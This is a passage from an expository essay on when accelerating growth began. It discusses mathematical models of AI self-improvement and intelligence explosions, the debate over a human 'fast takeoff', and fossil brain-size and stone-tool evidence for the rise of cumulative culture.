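A loss term would give the model a clearer starting point. The general equation includes one, for things that die out or that people forget, but Bellina and colleagues set it to zero. If one item in 10,000 dropped out at each step of the example, a collection of ten would barely grow, while a collection of nine would shrink to nothing. The start would come when gains overtook losses, as with Henrich's skills.

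The approach is flexible enough to produce several kinds of growth curve, so fitting any one of them gives it little support. Counting every combination makes the rate of new milestones hyperbolic, while counting only pairs makes the quantity itself hyperbolic. Bellina and colleagues count pairs for world population on the grounds that reproduction takes two people. This justification is hard to accept, because a population twice as large has four times as many possible pairs but only about twice as many couples. For American patents, which grew exponentially, they count combinations of technology codes, the categories that patent offices use, and track growth against the number of codes instead of time.

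### AI that improves AI

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives acceleration a definite start. At first human engineers improve AI, and since their ability doesn't change, AI grows exponentially. Once AI is as capable as the engineers, it takes over their work. This handover is the onset of acceleration, because from then on AI's growth rate is proportional to its own ability, which makes growth hyperbolic.

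Kendiukhov illustrates this with processor speed that doubles every 18 months and engineers who start out 100 times as capable as the machines. AI catches up after about ten years and reaches infinity 2.2 years later. That second interval is always 1.44 times the old doubling time, however far ahead the humans were. It is longer than the single doubling time in the crossover equation because here the older growth stops at the handover instead of continuing alongside the new. Nobody can tell how near the handover is from the growth rate before it, since any level of human ability fits the same exponential trend. Kendiukhov adds that a real handover could be gradual, and that it could begin before AI matches people in general because AI might be especially good at developing AI.

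He also notes that if the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the engineer's ability, AI never reaches infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out what separates the two cases. In Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, A is some measure of AI capability and f(A) is the speed at which it rises:

dA/dt = f(A)

Rising by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives the singularity date, counted from the start:

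t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The curve reaches infinity at t* if and only if the sum is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and it requires f(A) to stay positive as A increases.

| Speed of improvement f(A) | Resulting growth | Reaches infinity? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exponential | No |
| A × log A | Double exponential | No |
| A × (log A)² | Exponential of a hyperbola | Yes |
| A^1.001 | Hyperbolic, with B = 0.001 | Yes |
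| A² | Simple hyperbola | Yes |

In double exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially. This growth is superexponential but has no singularity. Henrich's model produces it once skills feed back into population. Among smooth equations for the growth of a quantity A, it occupies a narrow range in which the rate of increase rises faster than A but slower than A to any power above 1. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another.

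The band becomes much wider when the loop takes time. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If A starts at 1 and follows the equation dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the improvement instead arrives in steps one unit apart, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then above 3 million, growing extraordinarily fast but remaining finite at every step.

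For a stepwise process to reach infinity in a finite time, it must fit in infinitely many generations, so the generation times must have a finite sum. Generation times that keep halving, like the doubling times of a simple hyperbola, meet this condition. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. A must also keep growing past every level. Ord proves that these two conditions together are necessary and sufficient. The improvements don't have to get larger. Adding 1 to A each generation is enough if the generation times have a finite sum, but even multiplying A by a trillion each generation is not enough without one.

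An older thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how generations might shorten. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years.

Ord thinks real generation times have a floor. Any floor above zero rules out a singularity. Some loops in AI development, such as inventing a new generation of chipmaking machines, take decades. Training a large model takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but the improvements available from that alone would soon run out.

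His sketch of what would happen instead contains an onset:

1. Human researchers improve AI at a steady exponential rate.
2. AI takes on more of the research and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate.
4. Capability approaches some upper limit and levels off.

The onset is the beginning of the second stage. Acceleration is then a temporary transition between two steady rates. It would show in the generation time, which Ord suggests governments might require leading AI companies to report. Capability data are a poorer guide to where the process is heading, because a growth rate that rises by ten points a month can look like the start of hyperbolic growth but never produce a singularity.

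The doubling time doesn't settle the matter either, because it can keep shrinking towards zero while the generation time stays fixed, as in the series 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. A change of scale matters less here than it does for dating an onset, because a quantity that goes to infinity does so on a logarithmic scale too. Measures such as METR's time horizon are exceptions, because they could in principle become infinite when a model stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even if it lacked other abilities.

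Generation times matter for the older loops too. Kremer's loop depends on births, and people take a couple of decades to grow up. His simple model ignores this delay by letting population adjust instantly, which is reasonable when a doubling takes thousands of years but not when it takes forty years. In a later version, where population adjusts more slowly, technology grows faster than population and incomes rise. If people also have fewer children once they are rich enough, population growth eventually falls.

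### The dispute over the human "fast takeoff"

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor several million years ago. Human brains are now three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but the gap in ability is far greater. People who study AI have argued at length about why, because the answer might indicate whether machines will make a similar leap. Some think the human line crossed a sharp threshold in ability. Others think its rise only looks sudden because evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that now stand out.

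The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out the second view in 2018. Chimpanzees did not survive by designing tools, doing science or building up culture, so evolution selected only weakly for these abilities, and small changes to a chimpanzee might improve them greatly. In Christiano's account, traits improve steadily while evolution is selecting for them, but other traits can change abruptly. When conditions changed and culture became advantageous, it improved quickly. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

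Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance abruptly, replied that this doesn't explain the most important fact, which is that brains selected for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other people could also build nuclear reactors. Because evolution adds only a few genes at a time, he argues, a fairly small change in design must have opened up a huge range of new abilities at once. He considers this a fact about how minds work, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. He points out that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. He also objects that Christiano shows only that AI might develop differently, then treats smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

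Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, tried to find out what the disagreement turns on by asking why other animals have so little culture. He considered three explanations and gave each a very rough probability of being the most important:

- Simple culture is of little use to an animal until its other abilities are well developed (40%).
- Simple culture would have been useful, but evolution neglected it (45%).
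- Cultural skills such as language are complicated and hard to evolve (15%).

The second explanation supports Christiano's view. Culture requires at least two participants, and a speaker gains nothing from a new word that nobody else understands, so selection acting on individuals could easily fail to favour culture despite its benefits. Ngo doubts this because other cooperative behaviour faced the same obstacle and still evolved, often by starting among relatives.

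The first explanation makes a threshold more likely. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first mistake comes, on average, with the tenth learner. At 95% it comes with the twentieth, and at 99% with the hundredth. A steady improvement in copying therefore produces a steep rise in how long skills last, without any sudden change in the brain. This could count as a sharp threshold if the proxy is the survival of skills, but not if it is the accuracy of copying.

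Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejected the idea that evolution had overlooked anything. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it quickly thanks to years of physics. The student's ability in algebra would jump suddenly without any sudden change in their physics, and it would be odd to call their earlier lack of algebra a mistake. Christiano's argument depends only on evolution having been selecting for something else.

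Others locate the threshold in culture instead of in the individual brain. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that in a species without culture, only genes carry information from one generation to the next, so whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass on part of what they learn, so each generation starts ahead of the last. On this view, going from no accumulated knowledge to a little is a much bigger step than going from a little to somewhat more. AI systems already learn from the written record of human culture, so they would not repeat that first step. Supporters cite tests in which chimpanzees came close to human infants at memory and at understanding physical objects, but did far worse at learning by imitation.

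One reply is that individual scientists and inventors have made outsized contributions, which suggests that reasoning ability matters as well as access to culture. Another is that if general reasoning and cumulative culture are separate abilities, it is a strange coincidence that both seem to have appeared in the same species at about the same time.

Henrich's later work avoids relying on the coincidence by making each ability a cause of the other. A large brain is worth having only if there is know-how to learn, but accumulating know-how takes large brains. Most species never get past this start-up problem. He suggests that human ancestors did because they moved from the trees to the ground, which freed their hands, made it easier to find and copy one another's tools, and forced them into larger groups for protection. After that, growing know-how favoured larger brains, which produced still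 more know-how. Henrich describes this account as speculative. If it is right, the onset is when this loop became self-sustaining, which could be long before its effects were large enough to leave a trace.

Ngo proposed a thought experiment to help distinguish the two main views. In every generation of a monkey population, breeders select the monkeys that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah, taking Christiano's side, expected these monkeys to advance much more smoothly than humans did. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the one humans made.

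## Fossil brains from early animals to Homo sapiens

Fossil skulls provide the longest record of anything resembling intelligence. The space inside a skull is close to the size of the brain it held, so palaeontologists can estimate brain volume in animals that lived long before the first tools.

### The animal baseline

Hanson built his doubling time of 34 million years for the largest animal brain from two trends reported by Dale Russell in 1983. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years. Relative brain size, meaning brain volume divided by body volume to the power 2/3, doubled about every 50 million years. Adding the two trends, with body growth weighted by 2/3, gives the growth of the brain itself:

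1/50 + (2/3) × (1/70) ≈ 1/34 doublings per million years

About two thirds of the growth therefore came from larger brains for a given body, and the rest from larger bodies. Hanson's 16 doublings amount to a 65,000-fold increase. He refers readers to Jerison's *Brain size and the evolution of mind* (1991) for the detailed history.

This is a weak baseline. One average over 550 million years cannot show whether the rate rose during that time. The sum also combines the two trends as if they occurred in the same animal, although the heaviest animals don't have the largest brains for their size. And the record brain size can rise while the typical brain stays the same, because more species evolve and some of them are extreme. Human evolution does not affect the series, since elephants and whales have larger brains than people.

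### Correcting for body size

Larger animals have larger brains, and much of the extra tissue seems to go into running a larger body. The usual correction for body size assumes that brain mass rises as body mass to the power 2/3. SAPIENS's *How Human Smarts Evolved* gives the example of a dachshund, which weighs about 27 times as much as a squirrel. The rule predicts that its brain should be 27^(2/3) = 9 times as large, which matches the actual ratio. An animal's encephalization quotient, or EQ, is its actual brain mass divided by the mass this rule predicts. Humans score about 7.5, dolphins 5, chimpanzees a little over 2, dogs and cats about 1, and rats less than half.

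EQ predicts behaviour poorly, although it became a common shorthand for intelligence. The anthropologist Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in 36 species, for example by checking whether an animal would reach calmly around a transparent barrier to get food. Chimpanzees and gorillas scored highest. Squirrel monkeys did far worse, even though their EQ is about the same as a chimpanzee's. The best predictor of performance was brain volume, with no correction for body size.

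Brains of the same volume can contain very different numbers of neurons, as the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found by dissolving brains and counting the cell nuclei. A capybara's brain is 190 times as large as a mouse's but has only 22 times as many neurons, because rodent neurons get bigger as the brain does. A human brain is also 190 times as large as a marmoset's, but it has 134 times as many neurons because primate neurons stay compact. A single curve of brain volume from early animals to humans is therefore hard to interpret. Volume is a better guide among primates, although Herculano-Houzel had counted neurons in only about a dozen of several hundred primate species.

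Her results suggest another possible onset, the change in brain design that let primates add neurons with so little extra volume. It came more than 60 million years ago, soon after primates split from the ancestors of rodents. It would have increased the number of neurons that later growth in volume added, without necessarily changing how fast volume was growing at the time.

### Hominin skulls

*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) estimated how brain size depends on body mass in more than 200 primate species, allowing for similarities between closely related species. It left out hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, so that human brains would not distort the estimate. By this estimate, a primate with a human's body mass should have a brain of about 438 ml. The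 human figure in the paper's data is 1,478 ml, more than three times as much.

The volumes below come from their dataset, and the dates are the ranges usually given for each species.

| Species | Million years ago | Mean volume (ml) | Skulls | Above prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 | 458 | 6 | 59% |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 3.3–2.1 | 464 | 8 | 57% |
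| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.4 | 609 | 6 | 98% |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9–0.1 | 969 | 40 | 121% |
| Neanderthals | 0.4–0.04 | 1,426 | 23 | 201% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.3 to present | 1,478 | 66 | 238% |

Mean brain volume rose by 59% from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, but body mass in the dataset rose from 32 to 57 kg, so brain size relative to the prediction (last column) rose by only 11%. *Homo sapiens* has the same body mass as *Homo erectus*, so its 53% increase in volume is also a 53% increase in relative brain size. Raw volume therefore shows a large jump about 2 million years ago, when DeSilva and colleagues date the onset, while relative volume shows more of the growth happening later. The body mass for *Homo habilis* comes from only two individuals, so the 11% could easily be wrong.

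Two reviews agree that correcting for body size matters, but they date the changes differently. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that brain growth at first closely tracked body weight, then became more independent of it over the last 500,000 years. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*, published in 2026, places two jumps in relative brain size at a little over 2 million and about 300,000 years ago, with very little change between them. It attributes the most recent rise largely to shrinking bodies, which means that relative brain size can increase even when brains do not get larger.

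### Steady growth or steps

Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, studied the whole hominin family between 3.2 and 0.5 million years ago. They grouped skull volumes into periods of 200,000 years and fitted six models. Three were simple models of no change, random drift and steady growth. The other three began with a long standstill and then switched to drift, growth or a standstill at a new level. Steady growth fitted best by far, with an R² of 0.68.

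The average brain size of a whole family of species can rise without any species' brain growing, if small-brained species die out. Du and colleagues therefore separated growth within lineages from the arrival and disappearance of species. Growth within lineages accounted for 88% of the increase when they sorted the fossils into a few species, and 64% when they sorted them into many. Species turnover mattered most from 2 to 1.7 million years ago and again from 1.4 to 1.1 million years ago, so some of the apparent acceleration near 2 million years ago may be due to larger-brained species replacing smaller-brained ones.

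Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, also found that brains grew within species. They used 285 skull volumes and corrected for body mass. Since dates, family trees and species labels are all uncertain, they repeated each analysis on 1,000 versions of the data. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier ones, and the team detected no change in brain size when one species split into two. They take this as evidence against the idea that brains grew in short bursts as new species formed. But 184 of the skulls had no matching body mass, so for each one the team drew a value at random from the range known for its species.

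Gingerich's apparently conflicting result, two periods of growth with a standstill between them, depends on the length of the time intervals he used. His series covers 233 specimens from 14 earlier studies, and he chose intervals of 100,000 years because the fossils are dated to roughly that precision. With 50,000-year intervals, the two bursts of growth can't be distinguished from random drift. With 200,000-year intervals, the growth is clear, but the standstills look like drift. A single line through all the data shows steady growth, with brain volume doubling every 1.7 million years. This is about 20 times as fast as Hanson's animal baseline, although the comparison favors hominins, since people study this lineage precisely because its brains grew so much.

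The dates of the turning points are uncertain. In Gingerich's tests, statistically significant growth can start as early as 2.3 million years ago, while the standstill before it can last until 1.7 million years ago. The similar overlap for the later burst runs from 1.1 million to 400,000 years ago. He finds no simple match between any of the turning points and known changes in climate, animal life or hominin behaviour.

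Du and colleagues reconcile steady growth with steps by arguing that brains likely grew in episodes, with pauses too short for the fossil record to show. Natural selection of typical strength, acting without a break, should enlarge brains by about 20% in 300,000 years. Fossil lineages grew more slowly than this in every interval except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, likewise describe the increase as extremely irregular when examined closely.

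### Did the growth rate keep rising?

Of these studies, Miller and colleagues came closest to comparing steady growth with accelerating growth. They measured how far each hominin species stood above the primate prediction and fitted four models to the results. They compared the models using AICc, which rewards good fit and penalises complexity; lower scores are better. Steady growth scored −17.6, accelerating change with no preferred direction −21.9, and accelerating growth −23.4. This is decent evidence against steady growth, but it rests on only about ten species averages.

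Püschel and colleagues tested for acceleration using individual skulls. Brain size rose more steeply within later species (the correlation between steepness and date was 0.74), and most steeply within Neanderthals. But their model with an acceleration term fitted less well than one that gave each species its own rate (scores of −888 and −939 respectively, where lower is better). The two models also differ in other ways, so the scores don't establish whether growth accelerated. Brains may simply have grown at different rates in different species.

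| Study | Data | Pattern | Did the growth rate rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Volumes in 200,000-year periods | Steady | Not tested over the whole period |
| Miller and colleagues | Species averages, corrected for body mass | Accelerating | Yes |
| Gingerich | 233 specimens | Two bursts | Twice, with a standstill between |
| Püschel and colleagues | 285 specimens, corrected for body mass | Gradual within species | Yes, in later species |

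None of the four fitted a hyperbola. Püschel and colleagues cite a 1981 paper by Godfrey and Jacobs as an example of work that found it impossible to distinguish between gradual, self-accelerating and stepwise models of hominin brain growth.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart in fossil brains because they only separate clearly after several doublings, and brain volume has doubled fewer than two times since *Australopithecus*. As a rough calculation, an exponential and a simple hyperbola (B = 1) can both be drawn through 458 ml at 3.2 million years ago and 1,478 ml today. At the midpoint, 1.6 million years ago, the exponential gives 823 ml and the hyperbola gives 699 ml, which is 15% lower. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* were both alive then, and their average volumes differ by 59%, so the choice of which fossils count as ancestors affects the result more than the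 shape of the curve does.

The same hyperbola would not reach infinity for another 1.4 million years, while the curves that people fit to population reach it in this century or the next. So even if brain growth was hyperbolic, it was not an early part of those population curves.

### The recent standstill or decline

Gingerich's series ends with a slight fall in brain size between the end of the last ice age and the present. The data of Miller and colleagues show a larger fall, but part of it comes from comparing two different measurements. Their fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls have an average internal volume of 1,478 ml, while the modern figure of about 1,260 ml is for the brain alone, which doesn't fill the skull.

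DeSilva and colleagues date the decline to the last 3,000 years. The anthropologists Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed their data in 2022 and found no decline. They objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, leaving too few from around the supposed turning point to show what happened then. The fossils used by Püschel and colleagues can't settle this disagreement, because that dataset stops at the end of the ice age.

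Whether brain volume is flat or falling makes little difference to dating the onset of acceleration. Its growth rate is zero or negative, so it cannot show an acceleration that continues through farming and industry to the present. Anyone who wants one continuous curve has to switch to another proxy somewhere in the last few hundred thousand years, and then explain why the two can be combined.

### What larger brains say about intelligence

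Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the fossil record to ask whether adding more brain kept being worth the cost. His argument goes like this:

1. An animal can spend energy on its brain or on something else, such as its immune system. Evolution tends towards a balance in which a little more energy would do about as much good in either place.
2. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same work with 19%.
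3. If more thinking brought little benefit, or more tissue produced little extra thinking, the brain should shrink and save the energy.
4. Hominin brains grew as they improved. So better thinking must have led to more surviving offspring, and extra tissue must have produced worthwhile extra thinking.

He compares this to lighting. When lamps become more efficient, people sometimes spend more on light in total, because each unit of electricity produces more of it.

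The argument shows that larger brains gave a net advantage, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent a brain becomes when its volume doubles. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better-organised brains because, he argues, evolution could have enlarged a chimpanzee-like brain much faster if size were all that mattered. But he thinks the fossil record rules out the pessimistic view that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more brain, because our ancestors got from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* without anything like a hundredfold increase in brain size.

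He describes the curve of hominin brain size as "linear or moderately superlinear" and warns against reading too much into the upward bend, which may partly reflect increasing selection on brains. This selection probably grew stronger as hominins came to compete more through intelligence, so brains could have grown faster even if each improvement was no more valuable than the last.

Yudkowsky thinks stronger selection could not have hidden a steep fall in the value of each improvement, because mutations with small advantages rarely spread and take a long time when they do. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about 2 × ln(N)/s generations if it does. In a population of half a million, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread, or about 22,000 years. With a 0.03% advantage, it takes more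 than 2 million years and has only a 0.06% chance of spreading at all. If improvements had become that small, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

Henrich's cultural explanation is that the benefits of a large brain outweigh its drawbacks only when there is know-how to learn from others. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only that the benefit was high. But if brains grew because there was more and more to learn, then skull volume partly tracks the growth of culture, and an acceleration in skull volume need not mean that brain tissue was getting any better at thinking.

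González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, challenges Yudkowsky's inference more directly. His mathematical model reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without any direct selection for larger brains. Brains grow in the model because their size is genetically linked to a trait that is under selection, the number of ovarian follicles that mature late in development. The link appears only under certain conditions, including a challenging environment and what seems to be cumulative culture. If this is what happened, the growth of hominin brains is not evidence that the benefits of larger brains outweighed their drawbacks. The model shows only that this history is possible.

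The fossil evidence for the cultural view is mixed. Miller and colleagues and Püschel and colleagues both say that accelerating growth fits a feedback loop between brains and culture, but that it also fits loops involving language or social competition. Tattersall and colleagues argue that because brain growth was episodic and irregular, social interactions among hominins are unlikely to have driven it. They add that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo* at the same time, so an explanation has to cover all three. Culture could explain the growth in all three if each had inherited some capacity for social learning. But culture did not always require a large brain. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml, smaller than the average *Australopithecus*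 brain.

Timing is a more direct test. If culture made larger brains advantageous, signs of it should appear by the time brains began to grow. Gingerich's later period of growth, from about 700,000 years ago, starts close to Paige and Perreault's date of 600,000 years ago for reliance on cumulative culture. His earlier period starts 1.4 million years before that date, so culture can explain it only if simpler kinds of social learning already made larger brains advantageous.

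## Stone tools, symbols and the start of cumulative culture

Stone tools record changes in know-how more directly than skulls do. They survive for millions of years, and archaeologists can often work out from the marks on them how they were made. The date of 600,000 years ago for reliance on cumulative culture comes from counting the steps needed to make them.

### Counting steps

Paige and Perreault compared 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. Each step in a sequence is a distinct technique, such as striking with a hard hammer, rotating the core (the stone that the flakes come off) or heating the stone to make it flake more easily. Paige and Perreault (2023) list 33 of these techniques in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*. They used published descriptions of tools to identify which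 techniques the makers had used. Each technique counts once, however often the maker repeats it, so the score measures variety more than effort.

They also needed to know how many steps toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, a doctoral thesis, describes three baselines:

- Chimpanzees that crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil use 2 steps.
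- Chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo fish for termites with a stick that has a brush at one end. Making and maintaining it takes 6 steps, including splitting the stick, trimming it and pulling the worn brush through a closed fist.
- Experimenters who struck flakes from randomly chosen points on a stone, with no plan for its final shape, produced sequences of up to 5 steps. Some of the results looked like handaxes.

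The 2024 study also used experiments with inexperienced human toolmakers. Its baselines range from 1 to 6 steps. The oldest tools, from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, took 2 to 4 steps to make, compared with 4 to 7 in the next period and 5 to 18 after 600,000 years ago. The longest sequence in Paige's thesis, used to make blades in Finland about 10,000 years ago, has 19 steps.

The top of each range partly depends on how many sequences the researchers found, since a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme case. The thesis has only 12 sequences from before about 800,000 years ago, and 28 from between then and the end of the last ice age. The median is more reliable because it doesn't tend to rise with sample size. It doubled from 5 steps to 10 between those two periods, then rose only to 11.5 after the ice age. So complexity did increase, but the typical tool changed much less than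 the most complex one.

### What the baseline can date

A short sequence doesn't show that its makers lacked cumulative culture, because people can also teach one another simple things. The baseline therefore gives a latest possible date for the start of cumulative culture, so Paige and Perreault write that hominins relied on it "by at least" 600,000 years ago.

The date also depends on how far a tool's complexity must exceed the baseline. In his thesis, Paige used a similar baseline and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by about 2 million years ago. The first sequence in his sample to exceed the 6-step chimpanzee baseline has 7 steps and is about 1.8 million years old. The date in the 2024 study is instead when tools became significantly more complex than the baselines. The two dates differ by over a million years, which seems to be mostly because one extra step was enough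 in the thesis but not in the study.

The 6-step baseline may be too high. Paige pooled every step observed across the group of chimpanzees, but a single termite stick may never have gone through all six. He also notes that these sticks could be a limited case of cumulative culture. Young chimpanzees take 4 to 10 years to master the whole technique, and few succeed. Without the termite sticks, the highest of his three baselines would be 5 steps, and more tools from before 600,000 years ago would exceed it.

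Some researchers think cumulative culture began with the Oldowan, the simple flake industry that appeared about 2.6 million years ago or somewhat earlier. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, tested whether people need to learn such techniques from others. Twenty-five participants who did not know the techniques each worked them out alone. This is good evidence that modern adults can invent Oldowan methods, but weaker evidence that hominins with brains less than half the size could, since they might have needed help.

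Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African record long enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the knowledge of how to make stone tools. This continuity doesn't show that Oldowan toolmaking was taught in every generation, because frequent reinvention would also leave an unbroken record.

Several other studies favour the Acheulean, the handaxe industry that began about 1.8 million years ago, or its later stages. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* found that Acheulean toolmakers nested one set of actions inside another clearly more deeply than Oldowan toolmakers did, while the estimates for Oldowan toolmakers and chimpanzees overlapped. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between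 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, because late Acheulean tools and stone-tipped spears are very hard to learn to make by watching. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a 2025 study of a site in Israel, points to handaxes that their makers also used as cores for striking a single planned flake. These dates are compatible with 600,000 years ago if that is when cumulative culture becomes unmistakable rather than when it began.

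Hominins also made things from materials other than stone. In Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi says that wooden structures, ropes or nets might have involved cumulative culture earlier and left no trace. The sample of stone tools has gaps too. Paige and Perreault's dataset paper lists South America, Asia and West Africa as missing, and most of the assemblages date from the last few thousand years. The dataset also doesn't record how many artefacts each site produced, which matters because a rare technique is more likely to turn up in a large collection.

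None of this shows that progress sped up. Paige's thesis tested separately for a change of pace. The best-supported dates for one fell within the last million years, but he warns that errors in dating, errors in measuring the tools and the larger number of recent sites could all affect the result. He also counted how many broad types of tool and core were present at 1,195 sites. The highest count, 17, comes from a site about 200,000 years old. Although the longest sequences kept getting longer after the ice age, no later site in the sample has a greater variety of types.

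### A revolution 50,000 years ago, or a gradual build-up?

The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued that human behaviour changed abruptly about 50,000 years ago, and has suggested that a genetic change in the brain caused this. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in 2000 that researchers saw a revolution because they focused too much on Europe. They argued that the components of modern behaviour came together gradually in Africa over a much longer period.

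*An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, by Ivan Colagè and Francesco d'Errico, lists 103 cultural traits and dates each to when it begins to appear consistently in the archaeological record.

| Type of evidence | Before 50,000 years ago | From about 50,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Long stone blades (330,000), tools with several joined parts (200,000), bows and arrows (65,000) | Eyed needles (45,000), very small blades (42,000) |
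| Ornaments | Natural objects (140,000), pierced beads (80,000) | Fully shaped beads (50,000) |
| Images | Abstract engravings (110,000), abstract paintings (64,000) | Paintings of recognisable things (45,000), carvings (40,000) |
| Exchange | Raw materials (300,000), exotic goods (105,000) | No new type |
| Burial | Formal graves (120,000) | Cemeteries (11,000) |

The earlier finds show that symbols and complex tools did not all begin 50,000 years ago, but the pace of invention could still have risen. Counting the entries in the full list gives the following rates.

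| Years ago | New traits | New traits per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million to 600,000 | 7 | 0.05 |
| 600,000 to 200,000 | 22 | 0.6 |
| 200,000 to 100,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 to 50,000 | 25 | 5.0 |
| 50,000 to 6,000 | 27 | 6.1 |

On these figures, the largest recent increase in the rate came about 100,000 years ago, and the rate barely changed 50,000 years ago. Counting over shorter periods gives more support to the later date. Nineteen traits appear between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, after only one in the previous 10,000 years, but 20 had already appeared between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago. Seven of the 19 are kinds of painting, engraving or carving, so the size of that group depends partly on how finely Colagè and d'Errico divided up art.

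The growth rate of the total also seems to have risen. The list reaches 13 traits by 1.5 million years ago, passes 26 by 400,000 years ago and reaches 52 by 100,000 years ago, so the first doubling took about 1.1 million years and the next took 300,000. The total then nearly doubled again, to 103, in less than 100,000 years. Shortening doubling times are a sign of superexponential growth, but this evidence is only suggestive because the researchers chose which traits to include, and recent inventions are easier to find and to tell apart.

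Dates also depend on whether one counts the first consistent appearance or the earliest isolated find. Colagè and d'Errico date barbed bone points to 95,000 years ago, but *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) cites evidence of such points from 800,000 years ago. The first consistent appearance is the better criterion for cumulative culture because a consistent record shows that people kept passing an idea on, while an isolated find can show only that someone had it. However, this criterion produces later dates wherever few sites survive.

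Colagè and d'Errico tested whether poor preservation had distorted their sequence. They scored each trait on how well it survives, how continuously it appears, how common it is and how easy it is to recognise. Together these scores explained only 3% of the variation in the dates. But the test can't detect traits that left no trace or show how many early examples have decayed. Colagè and d'Errico also cite Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who concluded that the rapid rise in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago was real and not a result of better preservation.

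Even a real rise in symbolic objects need not mean a rise in ability. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes found that present-day African foragers, whose ability nobody doubts, may leave very little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour because they move often and use perishable materials.

### Why language has no observed date

Speech doesn't fossilise, so every date for the origin of language rests on an argument that something else required it. Researchers have based these arguments on skulls, tools and the way people teach.

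Skulls and tool-making experiments both suggest an early date for language. Key notes that *Homo erectus* had developed new features in the frontal lobe, which includes an area closely linked to speech, at some point after 1.7 million years ago. People learn to make stone flakes better when a teacher can use gestures or speech, and making Acheulean tools activates brain regions involved in language. Key considers it possible that handaxes could not have emerged without language. But he adds that if complex language goes with cumulative culture, dated to 600,000 years ago, then language is more recent than the anatomy would suggest.

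For each of their 103 traits, Colagè and d'Errico judged the simplest kind of interaction that would have been enough to pass it on, from watching at a distance to explaining an action without performing it. They asked specialists to do the same and changed about 12% of their own scores in response. They concluded that by 600,000 years ago people could explain things while demonstrating them, perhaps with both gestures and words. Explanation without demonstration became noticeable only after about 75,000 years ago. They place the tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago.

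They found no abrupt change in teaching at any date, and take this as evidence against explanations like Klein's, in which a single biological change produced the modern mind. But the method may be biased towards a smooth trend, because anyone qualified to judge how people learned to make handaxes also knows roughly how old handaxes are, and may expect older skills to have needed simpler teaching.

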